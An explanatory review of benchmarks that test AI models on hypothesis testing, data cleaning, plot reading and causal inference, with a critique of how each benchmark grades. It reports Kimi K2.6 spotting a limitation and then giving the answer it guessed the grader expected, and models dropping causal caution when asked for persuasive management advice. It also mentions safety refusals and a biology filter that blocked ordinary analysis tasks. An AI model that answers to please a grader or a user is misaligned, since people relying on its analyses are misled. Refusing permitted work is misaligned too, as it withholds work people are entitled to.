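GPT-5.4's 58.3% on the hard tasks is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, since there are only two possible decisions. Answers that the scoring program can't read count as wrong, which lowers the figure somewhat, but GPT-5.4's score on the easy tasks suggests that it seldom gave such answers. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, scored about the same on the hard tasks, at 58.4%.

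On 32% of the hard tasks, none of GPT-5.4's three attempts reached the reference decision, whereas three coin tosses would all miss only 12.5% of the time. Most of the errors were therefore not random slips. The model tended to repeat an answer that the key counts as wrong, so rerunning the analysis and checking that the results agree would not have exposed these errors.

On the hard tasks, only about half of GPT-5.4's correct decisions came with a p-value close to the reference. Doubling the permitted distance raised the strict score only from 30.5% to 38.4%, so most of the p-values that failed the original limit were well outside it.

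Miao and colleagues inspected one run per task from two small models, one of which they had trained for hypothesis testing. The trained model failed the strict score on 213 of the 425 tasks. In 78 of these failures it had misspecified the statistical model or design, and in 65 it had mishandled a planted flaw or another data-quality problem. Miao and colleagues found no case in which the p-value was wrong when the sample, estimand, statistical model and type of standard error all matched the reference, so the errors came from these earlier choices rather than from the calculations.

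Both versions of the model scored much lower on tasks with planted flaws in the data. Under strict scoring, the trained model passed 57.2% of the tasks with clean data and 23.1% of those with altered data. The version without this training passed 33.8% and 12.1%. The two sets of tasks may differ in other ways, so the flaws may not account for the whole gap.

These scores come from models that already have successors. OpenAI, for example, has released stronger models since GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. P-Bench also covers only part of a data analysis. Every task has one hypothesis and a fixed threshold, so a model never has to correct for the number of tests it ran or judge whether an effect is large enough to matter.

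### The tumour-purity task

The purity of a tumour sample is the share of its cells that are cancerous. The task is to determine whether purity is associated with mutation burden, the number of mutations found in the tumour. A few samples have high *leverage*, meaning their values lie so far from the others that they can tilt a fitted line by themselves.

GPT-5.4 identified these outliers but still reported a discovery from an ordinary linear regression, whereas the reference analysis, a Spearman correlation, does not reject the null hypothesis. The model's code ran without errors and its report read well, but the outliers did not affect its choice of method. This is a particularly clear case of mechanical application because the model's error can't be explained by a failure to notice the outliers.

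The reference answer may not be the only correct one. The regression and Spearman's correlation estimate different quantities, and the task's question, whether purity and mutation burden are "associated", fits both. If the extreme values are recording errors, Spearman's correlation is the safer choice. But some real tumours carry very large numbers of mutations because their cells can't repair DNA properly. If the outliers are such tumours, they belong to the population, and an analyst interested in averages has no reason to reduce their influence.

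GPT-5.4's answer was poor on either view. An analyst who notices that a few samples might be driving a result should check, for example by rerunning the analysis without them. The analyst could then have reported that the linear association depends on a few tumours and disappears when ranks replace the raw values. But P-Bench requires a single p-value and a single decision, so a regression submitted with a clear warning would get the same score as one submitted without comment.

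### Where an answer key can be wrong

More than one method may be defensible, so Miao and colleagues don't grade the choice of method. They assume that an unsuitable method will usually produce a p-value far from the reference, but a suitable method can also produce one.

A practice task generated for training a language model shows how an answer key can reject a reasonable choice of method. The data are response times for 200 requests to two groups of servers, and a few responses are very slow. In one version, the model is asked only whether response times differ. The key uses a rank test, which gives p = 0.018, and lists Welch's t-test, which gives p = 0.071, as the "naive" method. An engineer who wants to know how long a typical user waits may well prefer the rank test. One who pays for total computing time needs to compare averages, which is what Welch's test does. With 200 independent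 requests, Welch's test may also be accurate enough despite the skew. A model that chose it for this reason would still reach the wrong decision according to the key.

Missing data cause the same difficulty. One P-Bench task is to determine whether seriously ill patients in a coma were more likely to die in hospital than those in a reference group. The file has 9,105 patients, but the reference analysis uses only the 5,732 left after filtering and handling missing values. Another analyst might estimate the missing laboratory values from the other columns, a standard technique, and so analyse a different set of patients. That analyst would probably still reach the same decision, since the reference p-value is 0.0001, but the answer might fail under the strict score.

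A key taken from published research also contains any mistakes in that research. Many of the difference-in-differences papers that Bertrand and colleagues surveyed did not try to correct for correlation over time. Rerunning such a paper's code would confirm its numbers without revealing the error, and a model that corrected the error would lose points. Expert review reduces this risk, but P-Bench's reviewers mainly checked that the request, the data and the key agreed with the source.

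None of this excuses the models' errors. GPT-5.4 agreed with the key on 93% of the easy tasks, so the keys can't be arbitrary, and ignoring the clustering in a trial is an error by any standard. But a score of 30.5% on the hard tasks doesn't mean that the other 69.5% of analyses were invalid. To estimate how many were, statisticians would have to read the rejected analyses and judge which are defensible. Stating the estimand in the request would remove much of the ambiguity.

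### Questions made to fit a toolkit

*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) covers more of statistics than P-Bench but gives the model less to work out. It has 404 questions on 18 topics, including 91 questions from StatQA. GPT-5.1 did best of the tested models, answering 68.6% correctly, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 66.3%. Both models date from 2025, and several generations of successors have since overtaken them.

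About half of the questions are practical ones that come with data. The models answer them with a toolkit of 35 ready-made functions, such as one for rank tests and one for survival curves. To write these questions, Zhu and colleagues gave a language model a function from the toolkit and asked for problems that a single call to it would solve. Human reviewers then checked the results. This makes the key unambiguous, but it also means that a suitable function always exists, so a model never has to decide that none fits or that the data can't answer the question. StatABench could test whether a model picks the t-test for comparing two averages, which is the choice that went wrong in the tutoring example.

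The result also depends heavily on the *agent framework*, the program that passes the model's instructions to the tools and feeds the output back. DeepSeek-V3 solved 53.5% of the practical questions with the basic framework and 85.4% with another, CrewAI. GPT-4o-mini rose from 25.8% to 68.2%. Qwen2.5-72B scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 with the basic framework but lower with CrewAI.

Zhu and colleagues examined 38 practical questions that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong and Qwen2.5-72B got right. DeepSeek-V3 called the wrong function or none at all in 19 of them, misread a correct result in 9, and made a formal error, such as using the wrong answer format, in 10. They classify the first two groups, 74% of the cases, as statistical errors and attribute the gap between the models mainly to statistical ability. But if DeepSeek-V3 overtakes Qwen2.5-72B in a different framework, some of the wrong or missing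 function calls must have had a cause other than ignorance of statistics, which makes it hard to say how many of the errors were statistical.

The 68.6% is not an error rate for everyday questions either. To prevent models from reciting answers seen in training, Zhu and colleagues rewrote questions that two older models had both answered correctly. They kept a rewritten question if at least one of these models then failed it, or if an expert vouched for its quality. This selection favours difficult wording. One rewritten true-or-false question is about checking results daily and stopping at the first significant one. It adds the condition that the effect is not zero. False positives can only occur when the effect is zero, so a question like this tests close reading more than data analysis.

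StatABench also has 30 open projects from modelling competitions that have no answer key. Another language model grades the reports, and the better of two agent systems scored about 62 out of 100. The grader's scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters.

### Hazards in raw data

P-Bench and StatABench provide tables already built from raw records. A mistake in building such a table can invalidate the result of even a well-chosen test. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, describe a file that lists the members of the S&P 500 share index. Each row has a date and a single string containing all the company symbols. A program that expected one symbol per row could extract the first and ignore the rest. The result would look like a normal table of returns for the index but would follow only one company.

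The DiscRun-Bench test has ten groups of tasks with raw data from fields such as hydrology, finance and public health. Each group contains known problems, such as unconverted units, gaps in coverage or sources that contradict each other. In one version of a task, the request mentions none of these problems. In the others, it usually points to one of them. Comparing the versions separates the ability to notice a problem from the ability to deal with one that someone else has noticed, which a single score would combine.

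One scoring program compares the prepared data with the correct values, and another searches the written answer for words that indicate a warning about the hazard. A model passes only if the data are right and the necessary warnings are present. The warnings matter because a correct table without one may rest on a lucky guess, and the next person to use it has no reason to check.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, mentioned 57% of the hazards on average when the request named none, and when the request pointed to a hazard, it mentioned that one 76% of the time. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better overall. But when the request was least specific, asking only to clean and prepare the data for analysis, Sonnet passed one of five tasks and Haiku passed two, a difference too small to be meaningful. Two weaker models passed none. Both Claude models now have successors.

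How often the models missed a problem depended heavily on the kind of hazard. Sonnet missed none of the 19 unit problems and Haiku missed one. When the format of the data did not match the supplied documentation, Sonnet missed the problem 18 times out of 19 and Haiku missed it all 18 times. A likely reason is that unit problems are familiar and have a standard fix, whereas finding a mismatch requires the analyst to doubt the documentation and check it against the file. An average score across hazards hides this difference and could easily mislead someone whose data do not match their documentation.

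Chen and Arifuzzaman also tested whether Haiku was unable to see the hazards or just did not mention them. They added a planning step before the analysis and a check after it, without telling the model which hazards to look for. Haiku then mentioned 74% of the unnamed hazards, up from 57%, so at least some of the omissions were not due to a lack of ability.

The scoring also adds some noise. A keyword search can miss a warning in unusual language, and it may reward a vague one that happens to contain the right term. In 22 of 147 runs, the scoring program rejected an otherwise acceptable answer because Haiku had wrapped it in one extra layer of formatting. Those rejections reflect a software fault and have little to do with judgement about data.

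### Plots that contradict expectations

A model can also get the right answer without using the data. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models three established data-analysis tests without the data files. Accuracy fell by 87% on one test, but only by 44% and 41% on the other two. The models could have memorised some answers and guessed others from general knowledge. Checking against an answer key doesn't reveal such guesses, because the answer that general knowledge suggests is usually correct. P-Bench's strict score gives some protection, since a p-value is much harder to guess than a yes or a no.

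*When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) describes a test, built by the data analysis software company Posit, in which the expected answer is wrong. The best-known example uses a classic dataset about cars, in which fuel efficiency falls as horsepower rises. Couch and Altman reversed the horsepower column without telling the models, so that a plot of the data showed efficiency rising. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw the plot and describe it. All three reported that efficiency falls with horsepower, which was true of the real cars but not of the plot.

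The test, called bluffbench, has 11 altered classics of this sort and 13 invented datasets whose column names suggest a relationship that the data don't show. One of the invented datasets has hours of study and exam scores, which are essentially unrelated except that everyone who studied for 20 to 25 hours a week did extremely well. A human analyst would want to know what happened to that group. In the first round, the three models correctly interpreted about 10% of the altered classics and 50% to 65% of the invented datasets.

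Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, gave three models similar plots with neutral column names such as *x* and *y*. The models described 85% to 100% of them correctly, so their errors did not come from an inability to read plots. In another experiment, a second copy of the model described the plot while ignoring the axis labels, and passed its description to the main model. The description was mostly accurate, but the main model tended to doubt or disregard it and reported the relationship it expected. This is a serious fault in data analysis, because an analyst who sees only what theory predicts will not discover errors in the theory or the data file.

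Newer models have largely overcome this problem. According to Posit, the best score on the altered classics rose from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 33% for GPT-5.2 in December. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 67% in May 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 73% in June. The last figure understates what Fable 5 can do, because in almost all of the samples it failed, a safety filter for biology had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

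The test had been public for months by then, so the newer models might have learned the trick from their training data. Posit found some evidence against this. Similar deceptions mostly failed in longer, more realistic sessions too. In a reversed version, the models altered the data themselves and then saw a plot of the original relationship, and they reliably noticed that their change was missing. Scores on this test rose so quickly that the other scores in this section, most of which come from models older than Fable 5, may be out of date.

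Because the old trick no longer worked as a test, Posit built a harder one, bluffbench2, around flaws that occur in real data, such as a sensor stuck on one value, two swapped columns, mixed units, and repeated measurements that look independent. The model first does some routine work on a dataset and then draws a plot in which the flaw is visible but subtle. In one case, about 30 points in a plot of patients lie exactly on a straight line because someone filled in missing cholesterol values from a formula. A model earns a full point if it mentions the flaw unprompted and half a point if it mentions it only after the user asks what the plot shows.

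Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shared the top score in July 2026, at 16%. No OpenAI model scored above 10%. The models seem to fail here for a different reason than in the first test. When Posit made the flaws slightly more obvious, the models usually pointed them out. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently found the problem in an earlier version of the cholesterol plot, which had about 50 points on the line. Posit concludes that the models now fail mainly because they can't see such fine detail. It also believes that human data scientists do better, but it gives no human scores.

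Some models added a fitted regression line to the plot without being asked. Altman and Couch (2026), in *AI Newsletter*, compared plots with and without a line. Fable 5 noticed the flaw in about a quarter of the plots without a line and in none of those with one. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share fell from about a quarter to less than a tenth. The pattern held for nearly every model, plausibly because a line and its shaded margin cover some of the points and draw attention to the overall trend. But the models chose when to add a line, and they may have done so mostly in plots whose flaws were harder to see anyway, so the comparison does not establish how much harm the line itself did. Posit could measure this by drawing every plot both ways and showing each model one version at random.

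## Tests on simulated data: telling a causal effect from a correlation

Real datasets don't record the true effect of a treatment, so the answer key for a causal question usually comes from another analyst's estimate, which rests on its own assumptions. In a simulation, researchers write the equations that produce the data. They can find the true effect by running the equations once with everyone treated and once with nobody treated, then comparing the average outcomes. They also know which variables they have hidden, so they can work out whether the effect is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine it. They can then ask questions that the data can't answer and see whether an AI analyst detects this.

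Fresh simulations also prevent a model from repeating what it has read. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) concluded that models could probably pass many causal tests by recalling facts about the subject. According to *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025), models have memorised some popular test sets for causal discovery, the task of working out which variables influence which.

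### How CausalDS builds a problem

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) describes a program that generates causal problems together with their answers. The program first draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Most graphs follow a small standard pattern, such as a chain or a confounder that affects two variables, and some combine several patterns. The program then gives each variable an equation that computes it from its direct causes and random noise. The graph and the equations together form a *structural causal model*.

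A language model turns this causal graph into a realistic scene by naming the variables and writing a short story that must mention each variable and every direct causal link. In further checks, a language model compares the names and the story with the graph and sends mismatches back for revision.

The equations then generate a table of data that leaves out the hidden variables. In many scenes the program also replaces some of the remaining variables with several noisy measurements, and gives the variables' exact values in only 4% to 15% of the rows. An AI analyst can use those rows to learn how the measurements relate to the variables they replace. The noise makes an effect harder to estimate, but it never changes whether the effect is identifiable.

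Some tasks need only a prediction or a correlation. Others ask for the causal graph or an estimate with a 95% confidence interval, or ask whether an effect is identifiable. Some ask about the effect on a particular group, such as those who received the treatment. The model writes and runs code, then saves an answer file for a program to grade.

If an effect isn't identifiable, the correct answer is to abstain, for example by returning an empty value, and any number counts as wrong. Abstaining when the effect is identifiable also counts as wrong, so a model can't do well by always answering or always abstaining.

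The realistic exam has 100 tasks, in a mix loosely based on published causal studies and other collections of causal questions. In those sources 99.6% of the effects were identifiable, so Leban and colleagues had to choose the share of unanswerable questions themselves, and they made 16 of the tasks unanswerable. The hard exam has 200 tasks, 56 of them unanswerable, and most of its data are very noisy. Twelve AI agents, seven of them open models, took each exam three times.

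### The irrigation problem

In one scenario, farmers in a dry region receive subsidies of different sizes for irrigating their fields. A farmer irrigates if the subsidy is large enough and the subsoil is permeable. Irrigation disturbs the topsoil, which increases erosion. Permeable subsoil reduces erosion because less water runs off the surface. The data record the subsidy, irrigation and erosion, but not the permeability.

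The model has to name the recorded variables that an analyst must leave out when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion by covariate adjustment, that is, by comparing fields that are alike in other respects. If no such comparison works, the model can answer "no_backdoor" when the effect is identifiable in another way, or "non_id" when it isn't identifiable at all.

Invented numbers make the problem easier to follow. Suppose there are four equally large groups of fields:

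| Subsoil (not recorded) | Subsidy | Irrigation | Erosion, tons per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permeable | High | Yes | 3 |
| Permeable | Low | No | 2 |
| Impermeable | High | No | 4 |
| Impermeable | Low | No | 4 |

Irrigation adds 1 ton of erosion on permeable fields, as the first two rows show. But irrigated fields average 3 tons and unirrigated fields average (2 + 4 + 4)/3, or 3.33, so a simple comparison suggests that irrigation reduces erosion. Permeability is the confounder because it makes farmers more likely to irrigate and also protects the soil.

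Comparing fields with the same permeability would give the right answer for permeable soil, but the analyst can't do that without the measurements. The only other recorded variable is the subsidy, and adjusting for it increases the bias. Among high-subsidy fields, the irrigated ones average 3 tons and the others 4, an apparent reduction of one ton. With the subsidy held constant, only the soil determines who irrigates, so this comparison reflects only the difference between soils.

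The subsidy is more useful as an *instrument*, a variable that changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment and is unrelated to the hidden confounder. High-subsidy fields average 3.5 tons of erosion and low-subsidy fields 3, so the larger subsidy adds 0.5 tons. It also raises the share of irrigated fields from zero to a half. Dividing one difference by the other gives

(3.5 − 3) / (0.5 − 0) = 1 ton,

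which is the correct effect on the fields that farmers irrigate because of the subsidy. Economists call this a *local average treatment effect*. It requires one more assumption, that a larger subsidy never stops anyone from irrigating.

But the question is about the average effect on all fields, and in this example nobody irrigates impermeable fields. If irrigation would add 1 ton on those fields too, the average effect is 1 ton. If it would add 5 tons, the average is (1 + 5)/2, or 3 tons. Both cases would produce the same data, so the right answer is "non_id".

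Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave this answer in all three runs. GPT-5.5 gave it twice and Claude Fable 5.1 once. Seven other models answered "no_backdoor" every time, which means they treated the instrument as sufficient.

The models reached this answer in different ways. Qwen 3.6 35B correctly found that the three conditions for an instrument held, but didn't consider that the method answers a narrower question than the one in the task. To answer the broader question, Claude Opus 4.8 assumed simple additive effects, which the story doesn't mention. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the instrument might give only the local effect, then decided that "the question likely comes from a course or dataset where they expect no_backdoor". Kimi's behaviour is arguably the most worrying for someone relying on the analysis, because the model found the limitation and then ignored it to give the answer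 it guessed was expected.

### Claiming too much and too little

On the 17 realistic tasks that asked for the causal graph described in a story, the twelve agents reproduced it perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. Three of the six failures were safety refusals by Claude Fable 5.1. But these tasks mainly test reading comprehension, because the story has to mention every causal link, whereas analysts of real data rarely get a complete list of causes.

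GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate on both exams, at 96.1% and 90.4%. These figures cover only the tasks with a discrete answer, such as a yes or no, a sign or an abstention, of which there are 34 in the realistic exam and 97 in the hard one. Here are the rates for five of the agents, with the realistic exam broken down further:

| Model | Hard exam | Realistic exam | Realistic: answerable questions | Realistic: abstention |
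|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.4% | 96.1% | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 81.4% | 100% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 83.9% | 73.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 73.0% | 72.8% | 96.4% | 45.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.0% | 66.7% | 96.3% | 34.4% |

Several models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. The realistic exam had 16 unanswerable questions, so the individual percentages are rough. The models differed more on the hard exam, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered about 9% of the questions it should have abstained on and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 48%.

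Leban and colleagues also classified the wrong answers. In 59% of the reasoning errors (796 answers), the model claimed that an effect was identifiable when the graph didn't support this. Nearly all of these errors involved an instrument or a similar variable, with 502 coming from scenes built around an instrument and 243 from larger graphs. The models did much better on another unanswerable pattern, in which the data include two variables related to the hidden confounder but no instrument. Ten of the twelve models correctly abstained on more than 92% of those tasks. The models can therefore recognise that a hidden confounder is a problem, but they often wrongly conclude that an instrument solves it.

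In 61% of the reasoning errors by the eight leading models, the mistake was already present when the model first named a method or judged whether the effect was identifiable. A long analysis does not show that a question is answerable. On the hard exam's unanswerable questions, models used a median of 116,000 tokens (pieces of text) when they wrongly gave an answer and 26,000 when they correctly abstained.

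Models also abstained when they shouldn't have, most often in cases that call for the *front-door* method. Suppose that pupils' motivation *U* influences both their hours on the tutoring software, *A*, and their scores, *Y*. Nobody has measured motivation, but the software affects scores only through the number of exercises completed, *M*, and motivation affects that number only through hours on the software. In the simplest version,

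*M* = *aA* + *E*₁ and *Y* = *bM* + *cU* + *E*₂,

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are independent noise. A regression of *M* on *A* gives *a*, because motivation has no separate influence on *M*. A regression of *Y* on both *M* and *A* gives *b*, because once hours are held constant, the remaining variation in *M* is noise unrelated to motivation. The effect of one more hour is *a* × *b*, and the analyst can calculate it without ever measuring motivation.

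On the 30 front-door tasks in the hard exam, the average pass rate was 40.8%, ranging from 4.2% for Gemma 4 26B to 86.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Some models detected the hidden common cause and answered that the effect was unidentifiable. This error and the misuse of instruments both look mechanical, since the model applies the usual conclusion for a familiar feature without checking whether that conclusion fits the rest of the graph.

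### Intervals that are too narrow

Every agent was overconfident in its numerical estimates. Only 39% of the 2,231 intervals that Leban and colleagues examined contained the true effect, instead of the intended 95%. The share was 79% when the variables were measured exactly and 29% with the noisiest measurements. On the hard exam, GPT-6 Astra had the top pass rate but came fourth in the overall ranking because its intervals were poor.

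In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close to the true value but the interval was too narrow to include it. The typical interval of this kind would have had to be 2.7 times as wide. Leban and colleagues describe these as correct estimates reported with too much confidence.

That description is too generous for small effects. In one front-door problem, the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, and called the effect "essentially null". This counts as a good estimate with a bad interval, because the scoring divides the error by one plus the size of the true effect:

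0.104 / 1.121 = 0.09,

which is well below the limit of 0.25. Yet the estimate is only a seventh of the true effect, and a reader would conclude that there was probably no effect at all. All eight leading models missed the true value in this problem in every run.

The cause was noise in the measurements, which weakens the apparent relationship between variables. In 99.5% of the failed numerical analyses by the leading models, the model had opened the file with the exact values, so it hadn't simply overlooked the noise. But 95% of those analyses used a standard formula for the interval, a bootstrap (which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the rows), or both. These methods show how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. They don't account for a bias that affects every sample in the same way, unless the analyst builds the uncertainty about the measurements into the calculation.

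### How much depends on the standard

Many applied economists, who use instruments routinely, would object to how the irrigation problem is graded. If irrigation adds the same amount of erosion on every field, the local effect is also the average effect, and the instrument is enough. Even without that assumption, a government deciding whether to raise the subsidy may care most about the farmers who would respond to it. Leban and colleagues concede that their abstention score measures whether an agent adopts their standard of identification, not whether its analysis is defensible.

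They don't always spell out that standard to the models. The printed prompt for judging identifiability forbids assuming equal effects, but the one for estimating an average effect doesn't. The irrigation question, as printed, doesn't mention the issue either.

Their results suggest that this matters. On the hard exam, the twelve agents correctly abstained an average of 78% of the time on questions about identifiability, 68% on requests to estimate an average effect, and 51% on questions like the irrigation one. These averages come from 8, 22 and 6 tasks respectively, and the tasks use different scenes, so the wording of the prompts may not explain the differences. A request for a number may also encourage a model to supply one, much as a request for advice can make it less cautious.

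Economists would also count some of the errors as mistakes. In one hard task with an instrument, Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledged that the instrument alone couldn't identify the average effect, then estimated it anyway by assuming the effect was the same for every unit. The instrument explained only 0.6% of the variation in the treatment. The method divides by the instrument's effect on the treatment, so when that effect is close to zero, a small error can change the result greatly.

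The grading also gives no credit for answering with a range instead of a single estimate or an abstention. Suppose an analyst in the invented irrigation example knows that erosion always lies between 0 and 10 tons. Without irrigation, the average is 3 tons, as the low-subsidy fields show. With irrigation, half of the fields would average 3 tons and the other half between 0 and 10, so the overall average would be between 1.5 and 6.5. Subtracting the 3-ton average without irrigation puts the average effect between −1.5 and 3.5 tons. This range is valid and more informative than an abstention, but CausalDS would mark it wrong.

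The standard is lenient in another respect, since it can require an estimate that the data barely support. One task asks for an effect that the graph identifies by adjusting for a confounder. But almost everyone in the half of the data with the lowest values of the confounder received the treatment, and nobody in the top tenth did. An analyst can't compare treated and untreated cases in those ranges and has to extrapolate from the rest of the data. The true effect was 0.42, but reasonable adjustments gave estimates from 0.11 to 0.82, and Claude Opus 4.8 reported 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three runs. A careful analyst might well decline to give an estimate, which CausalDS would count as a failure.

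A written report could avoid much of this trouble with a sentence that satisfies both standards, such as "Irrigation adds about 1 ton on fields that respond to the subsidy; the average for all fields is the same only if the effect doesn't depend on the soil." CausalDS doesn't test whether models would write such a sentence, because they answer the irrigation question with a label.

### Tests built from published studies

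*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tests models on real research. It takes 174 questions, along with the real datasets, from 73 published papers, mainly in political science, and three textbooks. The most common designs are difference-in-differences, with 67 questions, and regression discontinuity, with 44, which compares cases just above and below a cutoff. Another 22 questions use instrumental variables.

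The model has to describe a research design and then estimate the effect, and Sawarni and colleagues score the two steps separately. A complete design includes the strategy, the estimand, the treatment, the outcome, the control variables and details such as the cutoff. The controls must include every variable needed to remove confounding and exclude any that would introduce bias, such as one that the treatment influences.

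A leading model chose the right strategy for 81% of the questions but got the whole design right for only 38%. A single wrong entry fails the whole design, so a model can score this low while getting most entries right. For example, if it got each of five independent entries right 82% of the time, it would get all five right in 0.82⁵, or 37%, of cases. Still, one wrong control variable can bias an estimate even when the strategy is right.

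The two tests overlap in how they treat instruments. Sawarni and colleagues accept an instrument as a valid strategy, but their answer key usually gives the local effect as the estimand. A model that correctly chose the instrument but claimed to have found the average effect for everyone would normally fail this test too.

Their test can't measure whether a model abstains when it should, because they selected studies whose strategy was clear and defensible. The reference estimates come from analyses of real data, so nobody knows how close they are to the true effects. Since the papers and textbooks are public, some of the answers may be in a model's training data.

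*CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues) covers analysis from choosing a method to interpreting the result. It combines problems from published papers with simulated ones, so part of its answer key consists of known effects. According to Leban and colleagues, its scores reflect the choice of method and the error of the estimate but not the standard errors. The overconfidence that was so common in CausalDS would therefore not lower a model's score. *InterveneBench* (2026) criticises it for supplying the data in advance and concentrating on calculation, which leaves out much of the work of deciding which assumptions are plausible.

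### The "causal parrots" argument

In 2023, Zečević and three colleagues called language models "causal parrots", meaning that they talk about causes without being able to reason about them. Their work included a set of 20 questions about causal chains of 3 to 10 variables. *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, summarises their argument that models imitate causal statements from their training data and often rely on learned correlations instead of causal inference.

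Two other tests from that period were designed to separate reasoning from recall. CLadder has about 10,000 questions, built from templates and a fixed set of causal graphs. Its prompts supply the necessary probabilities, and every question has an answer, so a model never has to analyse data or abstain. Corr2Cause has more than 400,000 questions that describe correlations between variables and ask what follows about causes. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) still uses it as one of seven tests.

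A question in the style of Corr2Cause might be whether *B* could cause *A*, given that *A* correlates with *B*, *B* correlates with *C*, and *A* and *C* are independent. If there are no hidden variables and no effects that happen to cancel out, the answer is no, because if *B* caused *A*, the connection between *B* and *C* would make *A* and *C* correlate. General knowledge doesn't help, because the letters stand for nothing in particular.

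Newer results support the parrot argument only in part. GPT-6 Astra's pass rates are hard to explain by recall because the test scenes were freshly generated. The pass rates don't show whether the model understands causation in any deeper sense, but an analyst's client mainly needs correct answers.

Weaker models sometimes answer according to the story around a problem rather than the problem itself. Leban and colleagues wrote four versions of each of ten problems, changing the story and variable names but keeping the graph, numbers and correct answer the same. They ran two open models once on each version. Kimi K2.6's score changed substantially with the story on one problem, and Qwen 3.6 35B's did on three. On two of the numerical problems where Kimi was consistent, its estimates agreed to at least ten digits across the four stories.

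In one problem with no identifiable effect, Qwen answered correctly for three of the four stories. In the fourth, the hidden confounder was rainfall, and Qwen claimed that the rain gauge and satellite readings in the data made the effect identifiable. Statisticians have a method that uses two such measurements of a hidden confounder, but it needs further assumptions, which Qwen neither stated nor checked. This is close to what Zečević and colleagues had in mind, because the model seems to have used an argument that suited the topic of rainfall without checking whether it applied to this problem.

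The argument is also stronger when nobody describes the causal structure to the model. In CausalGame, a set of simulated games, agents have to collect data and discover the hidden causes themselves. *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?*, an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that led the work, describes a game in which some drones survive and others don't. The agents rarely worked out why, and most of the time they didn't win.

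## Experiments that reword the request or the evidence

The education office could ask an AI analyst whether the tutoring software raises scores, or ask for help persuading the school board to buy it. If it attaches the same file to both requests, the analyst should judge the evidence the same way. The second answer may be shorter and more upbeat, but whether the eight-point gap establishes an effect doesn't depend on the request.

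To test whether models are consistent in this way, researchers hold the data fixed, reword the request and check whether the conclusion changes. They run each wording many times because a model's answer to the same prompt can vary between runs. The comparison is fair only if both wordings give the same information and ask about the same estimand. Some experiments alter the evidence instead, for example by renaming a drug or slightly changing a p-value.

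### Asking for scrutiny or for advice

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, compared requests to scrutinise evidence with requests for management advice. Four models answered both versions of six scenarios ten times each, for a total of 480 answers. Every scenario is about companies that adopted generative AI, and the evidence in each does not establish a cause.

In one scenario, several global firms cut staff after introducing generative AI, and those that invested more in AI tended to make larger cuts (*r* = 0.61). The academic version tells the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships" and asks whether the spread of AI causes job cuts. The data aren't enough to tell, because a firm's size or industry may influence both its AI budget and its staffing. In the advice version, a manager wants to present AI to a management meeting as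 a way to reduce the workforce and asks how to structure the argument.

Claude Opus 4.7, which was also one of the four tested models, scored the answers on this scale:

| Score | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Treats the correlation as causal, with no reservation |
| 1 | Adds only a general reservation, such as "please consider carefully" |
| 2 | Names a specific alternative, such as a confounder or reverse causation |
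| 3 | Also explains what a causal claim would need, such as a control group |

Okumura counts a score of 2 or more as keeping "causal caution". By this standard, the models were cautious in 91.7% to 100% of answers when the prompt asked for scrutiny, and in 6.7% to 18.3% when it asked for advice:

| Model | Scrutiny | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 of 60 | 11 of 60 |
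| GPT 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 of 60 | 4 of 60 |

The two versions don't contain the same data, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that a request for advice suppresses caution. Okumura writes that both contain the same data, but in the prompts printed in the appendix, the manager who wants to reduce the workforce mentions no correlation and no other firms. Okumura calls the omission intentional and describes the evidence as a background that both versions share. But each answer came from a separate session, so a model that received the advice version never saw the evidence and could not have misread the correlation, though it could still have questioned whether AI would deliver the savings.

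Five of the six advice prompts leave out the data, and the models kept their caution in only 1 of 200 answers to those five. The sixth says that report-writing time fell by 40% at a consulting firm that introduced AI, and asks how to judge whether another company should follow. Both Claude models and GPT 5.5 were cautious in all 30 of their answers, as they were when asked for scrutiny. Gemini was cautious in 4 of 10. This scenario isn't a clean test either, because "How should we judge this?" invites caution. A better experiment would add the missing data to the other five advice prompts and run them again.

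The p-values also exaggerate the evidence. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Okumura reports a p-value of 8 × 10⁻²⁴ from a test that treats 60 answers per version as independent. But in the advice version, Sonnet was cautious in all ten answers to one prompt and in none of the answers to the other five, so ten answers to a prompt gave no more information than one would have. The answers form six clusters, one per prompt. If each scenario counts once, the comparison is 6 of 6 against 1 of 6, and the same test gives a p-value of 0.015. Okumura acknowledges that repeated answers to one prompt are not fully independent.

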